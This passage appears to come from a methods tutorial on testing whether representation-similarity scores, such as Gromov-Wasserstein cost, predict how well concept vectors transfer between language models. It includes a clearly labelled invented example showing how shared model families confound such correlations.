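where $s_{AB}$ is the similarity score and $z_{AB}$ contains the sizes of both models, whether they share a family, and their tokenizer overlap. The term $\eta_k$ allows some concepts to transfer better everywhere, while $m_A$ and $n_B$ allow for good sources and receptive receivers. The researcher would fit this model with and without $s_{AB}$ on some model families, and compare the prediction errors for pairs that include a model from a family left out of the fit. If the score doesn't reduce those errors, it adds nothing useful, however high its correlation with transfer.

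Pairs that share a model are not independent. Eleven models form 110 ordered pairs, and one unusual model affects 20 of them. Armstrong and colleagues handled this by resampling whole models instead of pairs. With the map fitted on ordinary questions, transferred sentiment probes were 7.8 points less accurate than native ones. Resampling pairs gave an interval of 5.7 to 10.2 points, and resampling models widened it to 2.6 to 13.4 points.

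### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Models F1 and F2 belong to one family, and G1 and G2 to another. For each pair of models, a researcher computes the Gromov-Wasserstein cost and the net transferred share of a sentiment vector, averaged over both directions.

| Pair | Same family | Gromov-Wasserstein cost | Net transferred share |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 and F2 | yes | 0.10 | 0.80 |
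| G1 and G2 | yes | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| F1 and G1 | no | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| F2 and G2 | no | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| F1 and G2 | no | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| F2 and G1 | no | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The correlation between cost and transfer is −0.96. A standard test that treats the six pairs as independent gives a $p$-value of about 0.003, which looks like strong evidence that the cost predicts transfer.

Model family accounts for all of the relationship between cost and transfer. The two within-family pairs transfer equally well despite having different costs. Between families, the average share transferred is 0.40 whether the cost is 0.30 or 0.34. A straight line fitted to the costs has an average error of 0.046 in predicting the transferred share, while predicting 0.80 within families and 0.40 between them has an average error of 0.033.

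A test that accounts for pairs having models in common gives a very different $p$-value. The researcher keeps the table of costs fixed, reassigns the four model names in the table of transferred shares, and recomputes the correlation. Of the 24 possible assignments, eight keep family members together, and each of those gives exactly −0.96, so the $p$-value is 8/24, or 0.33. Testing more concepts in these four models wouldn't help much, because every concept would have the same six costs. The researcher would need more model families, and transfer would have to vary enough within and between them for the cost to predict the differences.
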